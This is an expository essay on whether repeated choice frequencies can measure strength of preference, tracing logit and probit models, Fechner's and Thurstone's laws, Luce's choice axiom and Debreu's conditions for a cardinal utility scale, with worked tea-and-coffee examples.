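# Choice probabilities as measures of strength of preference

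## What would it mean for choice frequencies to measure strength of preference?

People do not always choose the same way between the same two options, even when the circumstances seem alike in every relevant respect. Davidson and Marschak (1958) started from this observation in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, and psychologists and economists have since built many models of this inconsistency. In most of them, the more a person values one option over another, the more often she chooses it. Under these models, an observer can use choice frequencies to measure strength of preference, which is how much more she values one option than the other. Engineers use the same formulas to train reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers.

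Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and tea over milk 88 per cent of the time. Under one standard model, her preference for tea over milk is 2.0 times as strong as her preference for tea over coffee. Another model gives a ratio of 1.9, and measuring how far each frequency lies above one half gives about 1.65. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the ratios differ because of what the observer assumes about how choice frequency relates to strength of preference.

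The question here concerns a single person who chooses between the same two options repeatedly. Frequencies pooled over many people raise a further problem, since tea could have a 73 per cent share even if each person always chose the same drink.

### Terms and formulas

The choice probability p(A,B) is the long-run frequency with which a chooser picks A when offered A and B. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a classic example from a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee. The experimenters offered one man a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning X cents and a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. They varied X from 7 to 16 and made each offer 14 times. He never accepted at 7 cents and always accepted at 16. In between, he accepted some offers and refused identical ones, accepting more often as X rose. At an estimated 10.6 cents, he would accept half the time.

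Utility is the number u(A) that a model assigns to an option A. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and assigning 3, 2 and 1 to tea, coffee and milk conveys the same information as assigning 300, 2 and 1. If we can also compare the sizes of the differences between the numbers, the utility is cardinal, and only its zero and unit are conventional, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace how economists in the early twentieth century found that the theory of demand did not need cardinal utility, and came to hold that choices reveal only a ranking. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether someone's preference for hot chocolate over coffee is stronger than their preference for tea over herbal tea.

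The models that turn frequencies into strengths drop this restriction. On each occasion, they suppose, the chooser perceives the utility gap u(A) − u(B) plus a random disturbance, and takes A if the total is above zero. The typical size of the disturbance is the noise scale, σ. A large gap rarely changes sign under the disturbance and a small one often does. The result is a formula with an increasing link function F, which turns the gap into a probability:

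p(A,B) = F(u(A) − u(B)), with F(0) = ½.

A model of this form, with one F for all pairs, is Fechnerian, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. Two link functions dominate practice. The logit or Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve:

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/σ)).

In the probit or Thurstone model, each option's perceived value varies normally and the chooser takes the higher draw. With Φ for the cumulative normal curve and σ for the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws,

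p(A,B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B))/σ).

We can also invert either formula to calculate the gap from the frequency. In the logit model with σ set to 1, the gap equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| p(A,B) | Odds | Gap, logit model (σ = 1) | Gap, probit model (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.88 | 7.3 to 1 | 1.99 | 1.17 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.33 |

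The two gap columns use different units, because a logistic disturbance with σ = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.8, but the ratios of gaps within each column can be compared. In both models, the gap between tea and milk is about twice the gap between tea and coffee. The models differ more near certainty, where the gap that gives a choice probability of 0.99 is 2.3 times the gap that gives 0.88 in the logit model and 2.0 times in the probit model.

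Both formulas contain the utility gap only as a multiple of σ, so doubling every utility and the noise leaves every choice frequency unchanged. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) makes the same point about choices between gambles, where rescaling the utilities has the same effect on choice probabilities as changing the noise. A gap of 1.99 is therefore about two noise units, and comparing it with the gap for another pair assumes equal noise in both, which is a serious difficulty in its own right.

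### Direction, order and size

Someone who interprets choice frequencies may be making one of three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that if a person chooses tea over coffee more than half the time, she values tea more than coffee. The second is that if she chooses tea over milk more often than tea over coffee, the difference in value is larger between tea and milk than between tea and coffee. The third is that the frequencies can be used to measure how large these differences are, which is needed to say whether one preference is twice as strong as another.

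Inferring the direction of her preference from her choice frequencies requires the weakest assumptions. She must have a stable valuation, and the disturbance to it must push her towards each option equally often. The second condition can fail. Suppose that on six mornings in ten coffee seems better to her by one unit, and on the other four tea seems better by four. On average tea is ahead by one unit, yet she takes coffee 60 per cent of the time. A Fechnerian model rules out such cases by assuming that F(0) = ½.

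The Fechnerian assumption also lets us infer the direction of preference for pairs that nobody has observed. *Time will tell* (2018), a theoretical paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, shows that if a person chooses x over a third option z more often than she chooses y over z, then she prefers x to y. The paper states that this inference requires the perceived difference to have a distribution of the same shape for every pair, shifted so that its average equals the utility gap.

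The order claim rests on that same assumption of a common shape. Gérard Debreu used this claim to define utility in 1958. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues restate his definition in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025): a person chooses a over b with higher probability than c over d if and only if u(a) − u(b) exceeds u(c) − u(d).

A ranking alone is enough to order some preference gaps by size. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, the gap from tea to milk contains the gap from tea to coffee, so it is larger under any numbers that respect the ranking. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, therefore rejects the usual statement of the common view that utility differences are ill-defined when utility is ordinal. Choice frequencies add information about the order of two gaps only when neither contains the other, as with the gap from chocolate to coffee and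 the gap from tea to herbal tea.

There is good evidence that people generally choose less consistently as the utility gap between the options narrows. In their first experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave each participant 57 pairs of lotteries, estimated individual utilities from 20 of them, and used those utilities to predict behaviour on the other 37. Participants were less consistent where the estimated gap was small. Because the utilities came from separate choices, this pattern is not an artefact of fitting a curve to the same data.

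The experiments also bear on a rival explanation, that people vary their choices on purpose because they like to mix. A 73 per cent frequency would then reflect a policy rather than a disturbance. The researchers offered participants explicit ways to randomise and rejected the hypothesis that the mixtures participants chose matched the proportions in their repeated choices. When a coin flip cost money in a later experiment, participants took it only 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. Some people like to randomise, but this preference explains little of ordinary inconsistency.

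A general tendency for choices to be less consistent near indifference is weaker than Debreu's condition, which every pair must satisfy. In *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, Pan (2022) tested models with Fechnerian structure on repeated pairwise choices, and the results refuted the Fechner hypothesis. The two findings may well be compatible, because the tendency can hold overall while particular pairs depart from it.

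Measuring how strong a preference is also requires knowing the exact shape of F. In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) class the logistic and normal curves as "convenience" assumptions, which make estimation tractable but aren't grounded in a theory of how people decide. They use three imaginary computer buyers to show why the choice of curve matters. One shop adds a 10 per cent chance of $100 to the purchase, another a 50 per cent chance of $40, and a third a sure $25. All three buyers like the sure $25 best and the chance of $100 least, and a standard formula gives their utilities once their attitude to risk is known.

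| Buyer's attitude to risk | Gap, $40 gamble over $100 gamble | Gap, sure $25 over $40 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Risk seeking | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Mildly risk averse | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| More risk averse | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The order of the frequencies distinguishes the most risk-averse buyer from the other two. It cannot distinguish the risk seeker from the mildly risk-averse buyer, because their gaps fall in the same order, even though one buyer's gaps are lopsided and the other's are nearly even. A researcher who fits a probit model to enough data will still get a precise estimate of the attitude to risk, but much of that precision will come from assuming a normal curve. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter object that the margin of error on such an estimate covers sampling error but not uncertainty about the curve.

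In principle, the drinker's own choices could settle which curve is right, because the gap between tea and milk must equal the gap between tea and coffee plus the gap between coffee and milk. From the frequencies for tea over coffee and tea over milk, the logit model predicts that she will take coffee over milk 73 per cent of the time, the probit model 71 per cent, and a straight-line link function 65 per cent. A few hundred mornings of choosing between coffee and milk would be enough to distinguish the straight line from the other two. Distinguishing logit from probit would take roughly 2,500 mornings, or nearly seven years, even for an observer who knew the other two frequencies exactly.

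Knowing the curve is not enough either, because using differences at all is a convention. If we write v for the exponential of u, the logit model (with σ = 1) becomes p(A,B) = v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)), which is known as Luce's choice rule and fits the same data equally well. But on the v scale, the difference between tea and milk is only 1.4 times the difference between tea and coffee. Baccelli and Mongin describe such utilities as relatively cardinal, meaning that they are fixed up to zero and unit only once we have decided to represent the data by differences rather than ratios.

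### What "strength" can mean

So far, "strength" has meant whatever value the gap has in the model. In ordinary speech, it can mean at least three things. One is consistency, or how reliably a person chooses an option when the choice is repeated. Choice frequencies measure this directly, without a link function.

Another is what a person would give up or risk to get the better option. She might pay more, or work longer, to swap milk for tea than to swap coffee for tea. Gambles can also test this. If she would rather have coffee for certain than a coin flip between tea and milk, then her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the cardinal utility derived from choices between gambles, has a larger gap between coffee and milk than between tea and coffee.

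Each of these tests relies on its own assumption. Payment measures strength of preference only if she values money in the same way whichever drink she holds. Baccelli and Mongin, following a 1957 argument by Luce and Raiffa, hold that the axioms behind the utilities derived from gambles concern attitudes to risk, so refusing the coin flip may show only that she dislikes gambling. They have more confidence in choices between exchanges, such as when a person who owns a toaster and a floor waxer must decide whether to trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender.

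Strength can also mean felt intensity, or how much better the option seems to the person. Butler and colleagues tried to measure this by giving 138 people 100 choices each between lotteries. People chose by moving a button along a bar, and were asked to move it further if the chosen lottery seemed much better than if it seemed only slightly better. The answers shifted in the expected direction when the researchers improved one of the lotteries. The researchers could pay people according to the lotteries they chose, but had no comparable way to reward them for placing the button honestly, so the case for this measure depends on whether the answers follow sensible patterns.

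A preference can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. Suppose the tea drinker chooses between two vouchers for the same café that differ only in value, one worth $10.00 and the other $10.10. She takes the larger every time. By consistency, this preference is stronger than her preference for tea over coffee, because she chooses tea only three mornings in four. Yet she would give up no more than ten cents to have the larger voucher, and she might gladly pay thirty to have tea instead of coffee. If she were asked to show how strongly she feels by moving a button along a bar, she would hardly move it for the vouchers. Sacrifice and feeling can also differ, since if she is short of money she may crave the tea and still refuse to pay the thirty cents.

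Baccelli and Mongin raise a more general objection to treating choice frequencies as measures of differences in preference. They argue that the theory of inconsistent choice describes people who have no settled ranking, or who have one and make mistakes in acting on it, and that it would be strange to credit such people with a fine ordering of preference differences. This objection is too strong for the people who make mistakes, because errors can carry information about the quantity being judged. For example, people misjudge which of two lines is longer more often when the lengths are close, and we can confirm this by measuring the lines. We cannot measure the values someone places on tea and coffee in the same way, so the observer has to assume that errors depend on differences in value as they do on differences in length.

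Some theories are built on that assumption. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) distinguishes the ranking of options, the intensity of preference and the ease of a comparison, but uses a single utility function to represent all three, with ease given by the absolute difference in utility. This may be reasonable for tea, coffee and milk, but it does not fit the vouchers, which are as easy to compare as any two options can be even though the preference between them is worth ten cents.

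## How did psychologists come to measure value by how often differences are noticed?

Psychologists first used errors to infer how far apart things seem in studies of weights, lines and lights, where instruments can check people's answers. Gustav Fechner wanted to measure what no instrument registers, such as how heavy a weight feels, and he published a method in 1860. He built on Ernst Weber's finding that the smallest difference people could detect between weights or lines grew in proportion to the weight or length they were judging. For small lifted weights, that difference is about 4 per cent of the weight, according to Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850*, a teaching page named for the day Fechner had his idea. Someone who can just tell 104 grams from 100 therefore needs 1,040 grams to notice a difference from 1,000.

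"Just tell" needs a definition, because near the limit the same person is right on some trials and wrong on others. The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone gave one in *Three Psychophysical Laws*. The experimenter picks a rate of correct answers, usually 75 per cent. Weber's law then says that the ratio between any two weights a person tells apart at that rate is always the same. The law concerns only grams and frequencies, and could be true even if there were no such thing as an amount of felt heaviness.

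Fechner's law does concern felt heaviness:

S = K log R

Here S is the strength of the sensation, K is a constant, and R is the physical magnitude of the stimulus, as a multiple of the weakest stimulus a person can detect. Equal ratios of weight produce equal increases in sensation, so an increase in weight from 100 to 200 grams feels as large as one from 200 to 400.

### Adding up noticeable differences

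Textbooks usually derive Fechner's law from Weber's by counting steps that are just noticeable. Seventeen steps of 4 per cent fit between 100 and 200 grams, and another seventeen between 200 and 400. If every step feels equally large, the number of steps measures the difference in sensation. In the usual account, Fechner then treated each step as infinitely small and added the steps up with calculus.

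Critics objected that the steps are not infinitely small. The physicist Adolf Elsas pointed out in 1886 that a step that should measure 1 on the resulting scale comes out at 0.98 when the Weber fraction is 4 per cent, and at 0.81 when it is 50 per cent. As long as Weber's law holds, this error affects only the unit of the scale. R. Duncan Luce and Ward Edwards argued in 1958 that the method fails more seriously for other laws. If the just-noticeable increase equals the square root of the intensity, for example, a person can just tell 2 from 1 and 110 from 100. Fechner's calculus then gives the lower step a size of 0.83 and the upper one 0.98, although the method assumes that they are equal.

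Dzhafarov and Colonius defend Fechner against these charges. As Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) show in *The Fechnerian Idea*, his book contains two derivations of the logarithmic law, and neither mentions just-noticeable differences. Both start from the premise that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. Felt differences must also add up, so the difference from a to c is the difference from a to b plus the difference from b to c. If F gives the felt difference for each ratio,

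F(c/a) = F(b/a) + F(c/b).

The ratio c/a is b/a multiplied by c/b, so F has to turn multiplication into addition, and the only well-behaved function that does this is the logarithm. Just-noticeable differences can then be used to measure the scale approximately. The experimenter can make the approximation as close as they like by setting the required rate of correct answers nearer to 50 per cent, which makes the steps smaller.

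This answers the mathematical objection but doesn't support the premise about ratios. Weber's law does not imply that premise, and Dzhafarov and Colonius themselves ask why anyone should prefer it to, say, a rule based on differences between square roots. In their view, the lasting part of Fechner's approach is the idea of adding up local sensitivities. An experimenter can measure sensitivity at each weight as how steeply the frequency of "heavier" answers rises as the comparison weight increases, and can then add up these sensitivities from one weight to another. If sensitivity falls in inverse proportion to weight, the sum is a logarithm.

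Luce and Edwards proposed a more demanding task: finding a scale on which the frequency of "heavier" answers depends only on the difference between the two scale values, for both near and distant pairs. This is the Fechnerian model of the previous section, and Debreu's 1958 theorem gives conditions under which such a scale exists. Fechner's own procedure, as Dzhafarov and Colonius reconstruct it, yields a scale even when no single link function fits all pairs, but the scale then does not determine how often a person will tell distant stimuli apart.

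### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Handwriting has no physical magnitude that corresponds to its excellence, so neither Weber's law nor Fechner's applies to it. But educational psychologists had built quality scales for handwriting, drawings and compositions by assuming that differences judges notice equally often are equal. Thurstone wanted a theory of when this assumption was justified. He recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that, while teaching the classical methods at Chicago, he found it more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, than which of two weights was heavier. He tabulated the proportions and looked for an equation that could restore any entries he erased.

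The result was Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927. It supposes that each time a person looks at a specimen, she has some inner reaction that places it higher or lower in excellence. Thurstone called this reaction the discriminal process, a deliberately noncommittal name, since it did not matter to him whether the reaction was mental or physiological. It varies from one occasion to the next. When she compares two specimens, she picks the one whose reaction happens to be higher. The law is

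S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where

- S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, meaning the centres of the two distributions of reactions;
- x₁₂ is the proportion of judgments in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 71 per cent becomes 0.55 and 84 per cent becomes 1;
- σ₁ and σ₂ are the discriminal dispersions, the standard deviations of her reactions to each specimen;
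- r is the correlation between her deviations on the two specimens in the same judgment.

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions. This is the σ of the probit formula, except that it can now vary from pair to pair. The correlation r matters because a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which doesn't change the difference between them. If the gap equals one dispersion and both specimens have the same dispersion, she picks the better one 76 per cent of the time when r is zero and 84 per cent when r is 0.5. Contrast can make r negative, as when a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

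Thurstone meant the law first of all for a single observer who judges each pair many times. In its full form there are too many unknowns, because each new pair brings its own correlation. If the correlation is the same for every pair, five specimens are enough, since they form ten pairs and leave nine unknowns. Thurstone then added assumptions in stages: he extended the law to groups of judges, set the correlation to zero, and required the dispersions to be similar. In Case V, the simplest, all dispersions are equal and serve as the unit, which gives

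S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂.

This is the probit model with one noise scale for all pairs. It was also the unstated basis of Edward Thorndike's handwriting scale. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal dispersions to be more useful.

Thurstone used the normal curve to construct his scale, not as an assumption about the observer. He held that no scale exists until somebody constructs one, and he spaced his to make the reactions to a specimen form a normal distribution. This could still fail, because a spacing that works for one specimen also has to work for its neighbours. He reported in *Psychophysical Analysis* that the normal curve did not suit certain stimuli, although the distributions came reasonably close in most of his experiments. He later remarked that one can hardly expect a population's liking for artichokes or oysters to be normally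 distributed, and he proposed to rely on normality only within one person's repeated judgments.

Thurstone's equation contained no physical quantity, so he could apply it to almost anything that people can rank. *The Measurement Papers of Louis Leon Thurstone*, a bibliography, lists a 1928 study of nationality preferences and a 1930 scale for attitudes towards the movies. In an excerpt headed *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone says that measuring people's attitude to an object is the same operation as measuring the object's value to them. Around 1930 he also discussed utility with the economist Henry Schultz, and ran an experiment with one subject to test whether satisfaction from increasing amounts of a good followed Fechner's law. He called the results "quite encouraging".

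People's judgments of weight can be checked with a balance, but there is no correct answer when they compare offences or nationalities, so the only check is whether the proportions are consistent with one another. Thurstone accepted this and described his unit as "frankly subjective". But consistent numbers can still give the wrong distances, as one of his own examples shows.

### Equal frequencies from unequal gaps

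The principle behind the educational scales sounds self-evident: if judges notice two differences equally often, the differences must be psychologically equal. Thurstone disproved it in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* with three handwriting specimens that become harder to judge as they get better. Give specimen A a dispersion of 1, B a dispersion of 1.5 and C a dispersion of 2.25. Place B one unit above A, and C 1.5 units above B. If the reactions are uncorrelated, the law gives

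- B against A: 1 / √(1² + 1.5²) = 0.555, or 71 per cent for B;
- C against B: 1.5 / √(1.5² + 2.25²) = 0.555, or 71 per cent for C.

The upper gap is 1.5 times as large as the lower one, yet judges notice both equally often because the disturbance is also 1.5 times as large. (The online transcription of the paper inverts this ratio.) Thurstone's dispersions describe disagreement among several hundred judges, but the arithmetic is the same for one judge whose opinion varies from day to day.

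The example becomes more troubling if we add a specimen D by the same rule, with a dispersion of 3.375, placed 2.25 units above C.

| Specimens compared | True gap | Share choosing the better |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 71% |
| B and C | 1.5 | 71% |
| C and D | 2.25 | 71% |
| A and C | 2.5 | 85% |
| B and D | 3.75 | 85% |
| A and D | 4.75 | 91% |

How often one specimen beats another depends only on how many places apart they stand. An observer free to choose the link function can therefore fit the whole table with four equally spaced specimens and a single noise scale, and no comparison among these specimens will reveal the mistake. An observer committed to Case V has a better chance of noticing it, because Case V predicts from the two 71 per cent figures that C will beat A 87 per cent of the time instead of 85. But it would take more than a thousand comparisons to distinguish that difference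 from sampling error.

Thurstone also gave the converse case, in which equal gaps produce unequal frequencies. Judges see A and B clearly, while C is ambiguous but has the same scale value as B. He estimated that B would beat A in 90 or 95 per cent of judgments, and C would beat A in only 70 or 80 per cent. If the dispersions are 1 for A and B and 3 for C, and B and C both lie two units above A, the figures are 92 and 74 per cent. This failure is easy to detect because B and C split evenly against each other. Any Fechnerian model, whatever its link function, must therefore give them the same utility and predict that they beat A equally often.

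Dispersions differ more often for some materials than for others. Thurstone thought it safe to assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, where the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature. He doubted the assumption for English compositions, sewing samples and oriental rugs. He also gave the example of a beautiful specimen of handwriting in German script, which might provoke reactions that had little to do with the handwriting. The assumption tends to be similarly doubtful for the things whose value people most want to measure.

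### Luce's choice axiom

In a monograph published in 1959, Luce started from the choice frequencies themselves and postulated no inner reactions. His choice axiom is a condition on how choices from a large set relate to choices from a smaller one. Suppose the tea drinker can have tea, coffee or milk. The axiom requires that

p(tea from all three) = p(tea or coffee from all three) × p(tea from tea and coffee).

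She chooses as if she first decided whether to have a hot drink and then picked between tea and coffee the way she would without milk on offer. The ratio of tea choices to coffee choices is therefore the same whether or not milk is available. Debreu soon objected that this fails when some of the options closely resemble each other.

If the axiom holds for every set of options, each option can be given a positive number v so that the probability of her choosing it equals its share of the total v of the options offered. Values of 22 for tea, 8 for coffee and 3 for milk reproduce her frequencies from the previous section, where she chose tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and over milk 88 per cent. Offered all three, she would choose tea two thirds of the time. Multiplying every v by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, but adding ten to each would change them. The numbers therefore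 form a ratio scale, like weight in grams, with a fixed zero that Thurstone's scale lacks.

For pairs of options, Luce's model and Thurstone's Case V both make the choice probability depend on a difference in utility, and they differ only in the shape of the curve relating the two. Luce's rule for two options is the logit model with u as the natural logarithm of v, so multiplying every v by ten only adds a constant to every u. Economists call the version for larger sets multinomial logit, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that it is equivalent to Luce's rule.

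The shapes are very close. If one unit on the normal curve counts as 1.7 units on the logistic, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point:

| Gap, in standard deviations of the difference | Thurstone, Case V | Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, concluded that choosing between the theories would take thousands of observations on each pair. The models' predictions of how often the tea drinker would prefer coffee to milk differed by slightly more, 73 per cent against 71, because each model first had to match her other two frequencies exactly. Fitting all three pairs at once would spread the discrepancy across them.

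Bower's evidence for Luce's rule fits Case V almost as well. In a study by P. T. Young, rats chose sugar over wheat 55 per cent of the time and wheat over casein 70 per cent. Under Luce's rule, multiplying the odds for these two pairs gives the odds of choosing sugar over casein, which predicts that the rats will choose sugar 74.0 per cent of the time. Case V predicts 74.2 per cent. The rats chose sugar over casein 73.8 per cent of the time.

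Choices from sets larger than pairs can, in principle, separate the theories. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, examined models in which each option's value varies independently around its own centre, with a distribution of the same shape for every option. More than one shape reproduces Luce's predictions for pairs, but only the double exponential, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, also reproduces them for sets of three.

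Yellott explains what is special about the double exponential curve with an example in which people are offered coffee, tea and milk, first one cup of each and then k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same, and under the double exponential it does. Under the normal curve, people choose their favourite drink more often as the number of cups grows, because the best of many normal draws varies less than a single draw and the disturbances therefore matter less.

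Luce's formula can also describe choices that involve no comparison of values. Bower modelled a rat at the fork of a T-shaped maze with one black arm and one white arm. The rat looks down one arm at random and either approaches it or turns back and looks again. If it approaches on 30 per cent of its looks at the black arm and 10 per cent of its looks at the white one, it ends up in the black arm 75 per cent of the time, as Luce's rule gives for values of 3 and 1. Here v is the chance of approaching an arm on any one look, but an observer who fitted a logit model to the rat's choices would report a utility gap of 1.1. The model also predicted how many times rats would look back and forth before moving, and the predictions fitted two groups of 15 animals well.

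## Under what conditions do choice probabilities fix differences in utility?

Thurstone and Luce each proposed a formula and then asked whether people's choices fitted it. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu instead looked for conditions on the choice frequencies that guarantee a utility scale with matching differences, whatever the shape of the link function.

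### Debreu's theorem

The theorem has two conditions, which Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates. The quadruple condition applies to any four options:

p(A,B) ≥ p(C,D) exactly when p(A,C) ≥ p(B,D).

Suppose the tea drinker chooses chocolate over tea 80 per cent of the time and coffee over milk 73 per cent of the time. Because the first figure is higher, the condition requires that she choose chocolate over coffee at least as often as she chooses tea over milk.

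Every model in which frequency rises with the utility gap obeys this condition. In such a model, p(A,B) ≥ p(C,D) means that

u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

Adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides gives

u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D),

which means that p(A,C) ≥ p(B,D). In the example, the gap from chocolate to coffee and the gap from tea to milk both contain the gap from tea to coffee. Which is larger therefore depends only on the parts they don't share, chocolate to tea and coffee to milk.

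The other condition is that the options include one for every intermediate choice frequency. If a person picks A over B at least 80 per cent of the time and A over C at most 80 per cent of the time, there must be some option E such that they pick A over E exactly 80 per cent of the time. A menu of three or four drinks does not meet this condition, but gambles for money can, because an experimenter can adjust the prize by a fraction of a cent.

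If both conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that

p(A,B) ≥ p(C,D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

Any other function that does this differs from u only in its zero point and unit. Davidson and Marschak, who described the result before it was published, also listed the requirement that p(A,C) depend continuously on p(A,B) and p(B,C).

They also proved a similar theorem of their own, which makes it easier to see why a rich set of options fixes the scale. They define a stochastic midpoint between A and B as an option M such that the person picks A over M exactly as often as she picks M over B. If we give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, M must have a utility of ½. The midpoint between A and M must then have a utility of ¾, and we can keep halving the intervals to make the scale as fine as we like. We can then plot choice frequency against difference in utility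 to find the link function. In principle, this means we don't have to assume a logistic or normal curve, although it would require exact choice frequencies for a very large number of pairs.

Richness is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Ryan gives an example in which the better of two options is always chosen at least 75 per cent of the time, and more often as the difference in utility grows. Differences in utility therefore order the choice probabilities, but no option is chosen over another exactly 60 per cent of the time, so richness fails.

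The quadruple condition is harder to replace. It implies strong stochastic transitivity, but strong stochastic transitivity does not imply it. Strong stochastic transitivity is the rule that if a person chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. In another of Ryan's examples, choice frequency rises in a straight line with the gap in value until it reaches 75 per cent, then stays constant. If three options have values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.25, the person picks the first over the second 55 per cent of the time and picks each of them over the third 75 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity holds and the options are rich enough, but no utility scale can match the frequencies. The equal frequencies against the third option would require the first two to have equal utilities, and the person would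 then pick each of those two over the other half the time.

### With few options, many scales fit

Choices among three options test a difference model only weakly. Suppose the drinker takes tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and coffee over milk 73 per cent. In a difference model, the two utility gaps are equal, so the gap from tea to milk is twice as large. In the logit model, 73 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about 1, so tea over milk should have log-odds of about 2, or 88 per cent. The probit model predicts 89 per cent, and a model with a straight-line link function predicts 96. If she takes tea over milk 80 per cent of the time, all three models are wrong, but a difference model with some other increasing link function still fits. Davidson and Marschak point out that, with three options, the choice probabilities need only satisfy strong stochastic transitivity to fit some difference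 model.

In this example coffee has to lie exactly halfway between milk and tea because the two frequencies are equal, but usually they differ. Suppose she takes tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, coffee over milk 60 per cent and tea over milk 86 per cent. From these frequencies we can infer only that the gap from tea to coffee is larger than the gap from coffee to milk. If milk has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, coffee can have any utility above 0 and below 0.5. At 0.49, her preference for tea over coffee is barely stronger than her preference for coffee over milk, and at 0.01 it is 99 times as strong. The logit and probit models both put coffee at about 0.23, but this precision comes from the models' curves.

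Adding options narrows the range of utilities that fit the choice frequencies. Four drinks form six pairs, and the order of the six frequencies gives a chain of inequalities that the four utilities have to satisfy. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition does not guarantee a solution for finite sets, so the observer has to check whether any utilities satisfy the whole chain. If some do, there is usually a range of solutions.

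### Differences or ratios

The theorem fixes the scale only once we have decided to represent frequencies by differences. As in Luce's rule, we can instead take v, the exponential of u, and represent the same frequencies by ratios:

u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) exactly when v(A)/v(B) ≥ v(C)/v(D).

No further choice frequencies could settle which scale is right, since both predict the same frequencies for every pair.

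This change preserves the order of the preferences by strength, as long as we compare differences on one scale and ratios on the other. It does not preserve the claim that one preference is twice as strong as another, because that claim assumes that two equal steps, from milk to coffee and from coffee to tea, add up to a double step, whereas on the v scale the steps multiply. Length has the same ambiguity. We could give each rod the exponential of its usual length and multiply the numbers when we lay rods end to end, but nobody does because adding is simpler. Baccelli and Mongin therefore treat the ambiguity as a limit on what the scale means, not as a reason to give up on measuring preference differences. They show that utilities derived from gambles have the same limitation, because squaring or exponentiating the expected utility of every gamble leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

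### When the scale agrees with choices between gambles

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility also yields differences, but they need not match the ones from choice frequencies. Suppose the drinker's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are 9 for tea, 5 for coffee and 1 for milk, so she is indifferent between coffee and a coin flip between tea and milk. Suppose also that she chooses by Luce's rule, with the expected utility of each option as its v. Her majority choices then follow expected utility theory, but she takes tea over coffee 64 per cent of the time and coffee over milk 83 per cent. On the difference scale that Debreu's theorem gives for her choices, the gap from coffee to milk is 2.7 times the gap from tea to coffee, although the two gaps are equal in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

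Davidson and Marschak found that, for even-chance gambles, the two scales agree if the options are rich enough, the quadruple condition holds, and a coin flip between A and B is always a stochastic midpoint between them. This means that A is chosen over the coin flip as often as the coin flip is chosen over B. The drinker violates the last condition, because she chooses tea over the coin flip 64 per cent of the time and the coin flip over milk 83 per cent of the time.

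John Dagsvik extended the result in 2008 to gambles with any probabilities. According to Ryan, he added two axioms to Debreu's. The more important one, strong independence, requires that if a person picks A over B at least as often as C over D, this remains true after we mix all four options with the same gamble in the same proportions. The other is a continuity condition. If the person usually picks A over B and B over C, then they must usually pick some gambles between A and C over B, and usually pick B over others, depending on the gambles' probabilities. Together with Debreu's conditions, these axioms make u an expected utility.

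The drinker's choices violate strong independence. A gamble that gives her a one-in-eight chance of tea and otherwise milk has an expected utility of 2, so she chooses it over milk 67 per cent of the time, more often than she chooses tea over coffee. If we replace each of the four options with a coin flip between that option and tea, the frequencies become 52 per cent for the first pair and 56 per cent for the second, which reverses their order.

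Ryan shows that, given strong independence, Dagsvik could have replaced the quadruple condition with a weaker one, strong stochastic transitivity. This requires that whenever two options are chosen over a third at different frequencies, some mixture of the two is chosen over it at each frequency in between. The replacement makes the theory easier to test, because strong stochastic transitivity involves three options at a time instead of four.

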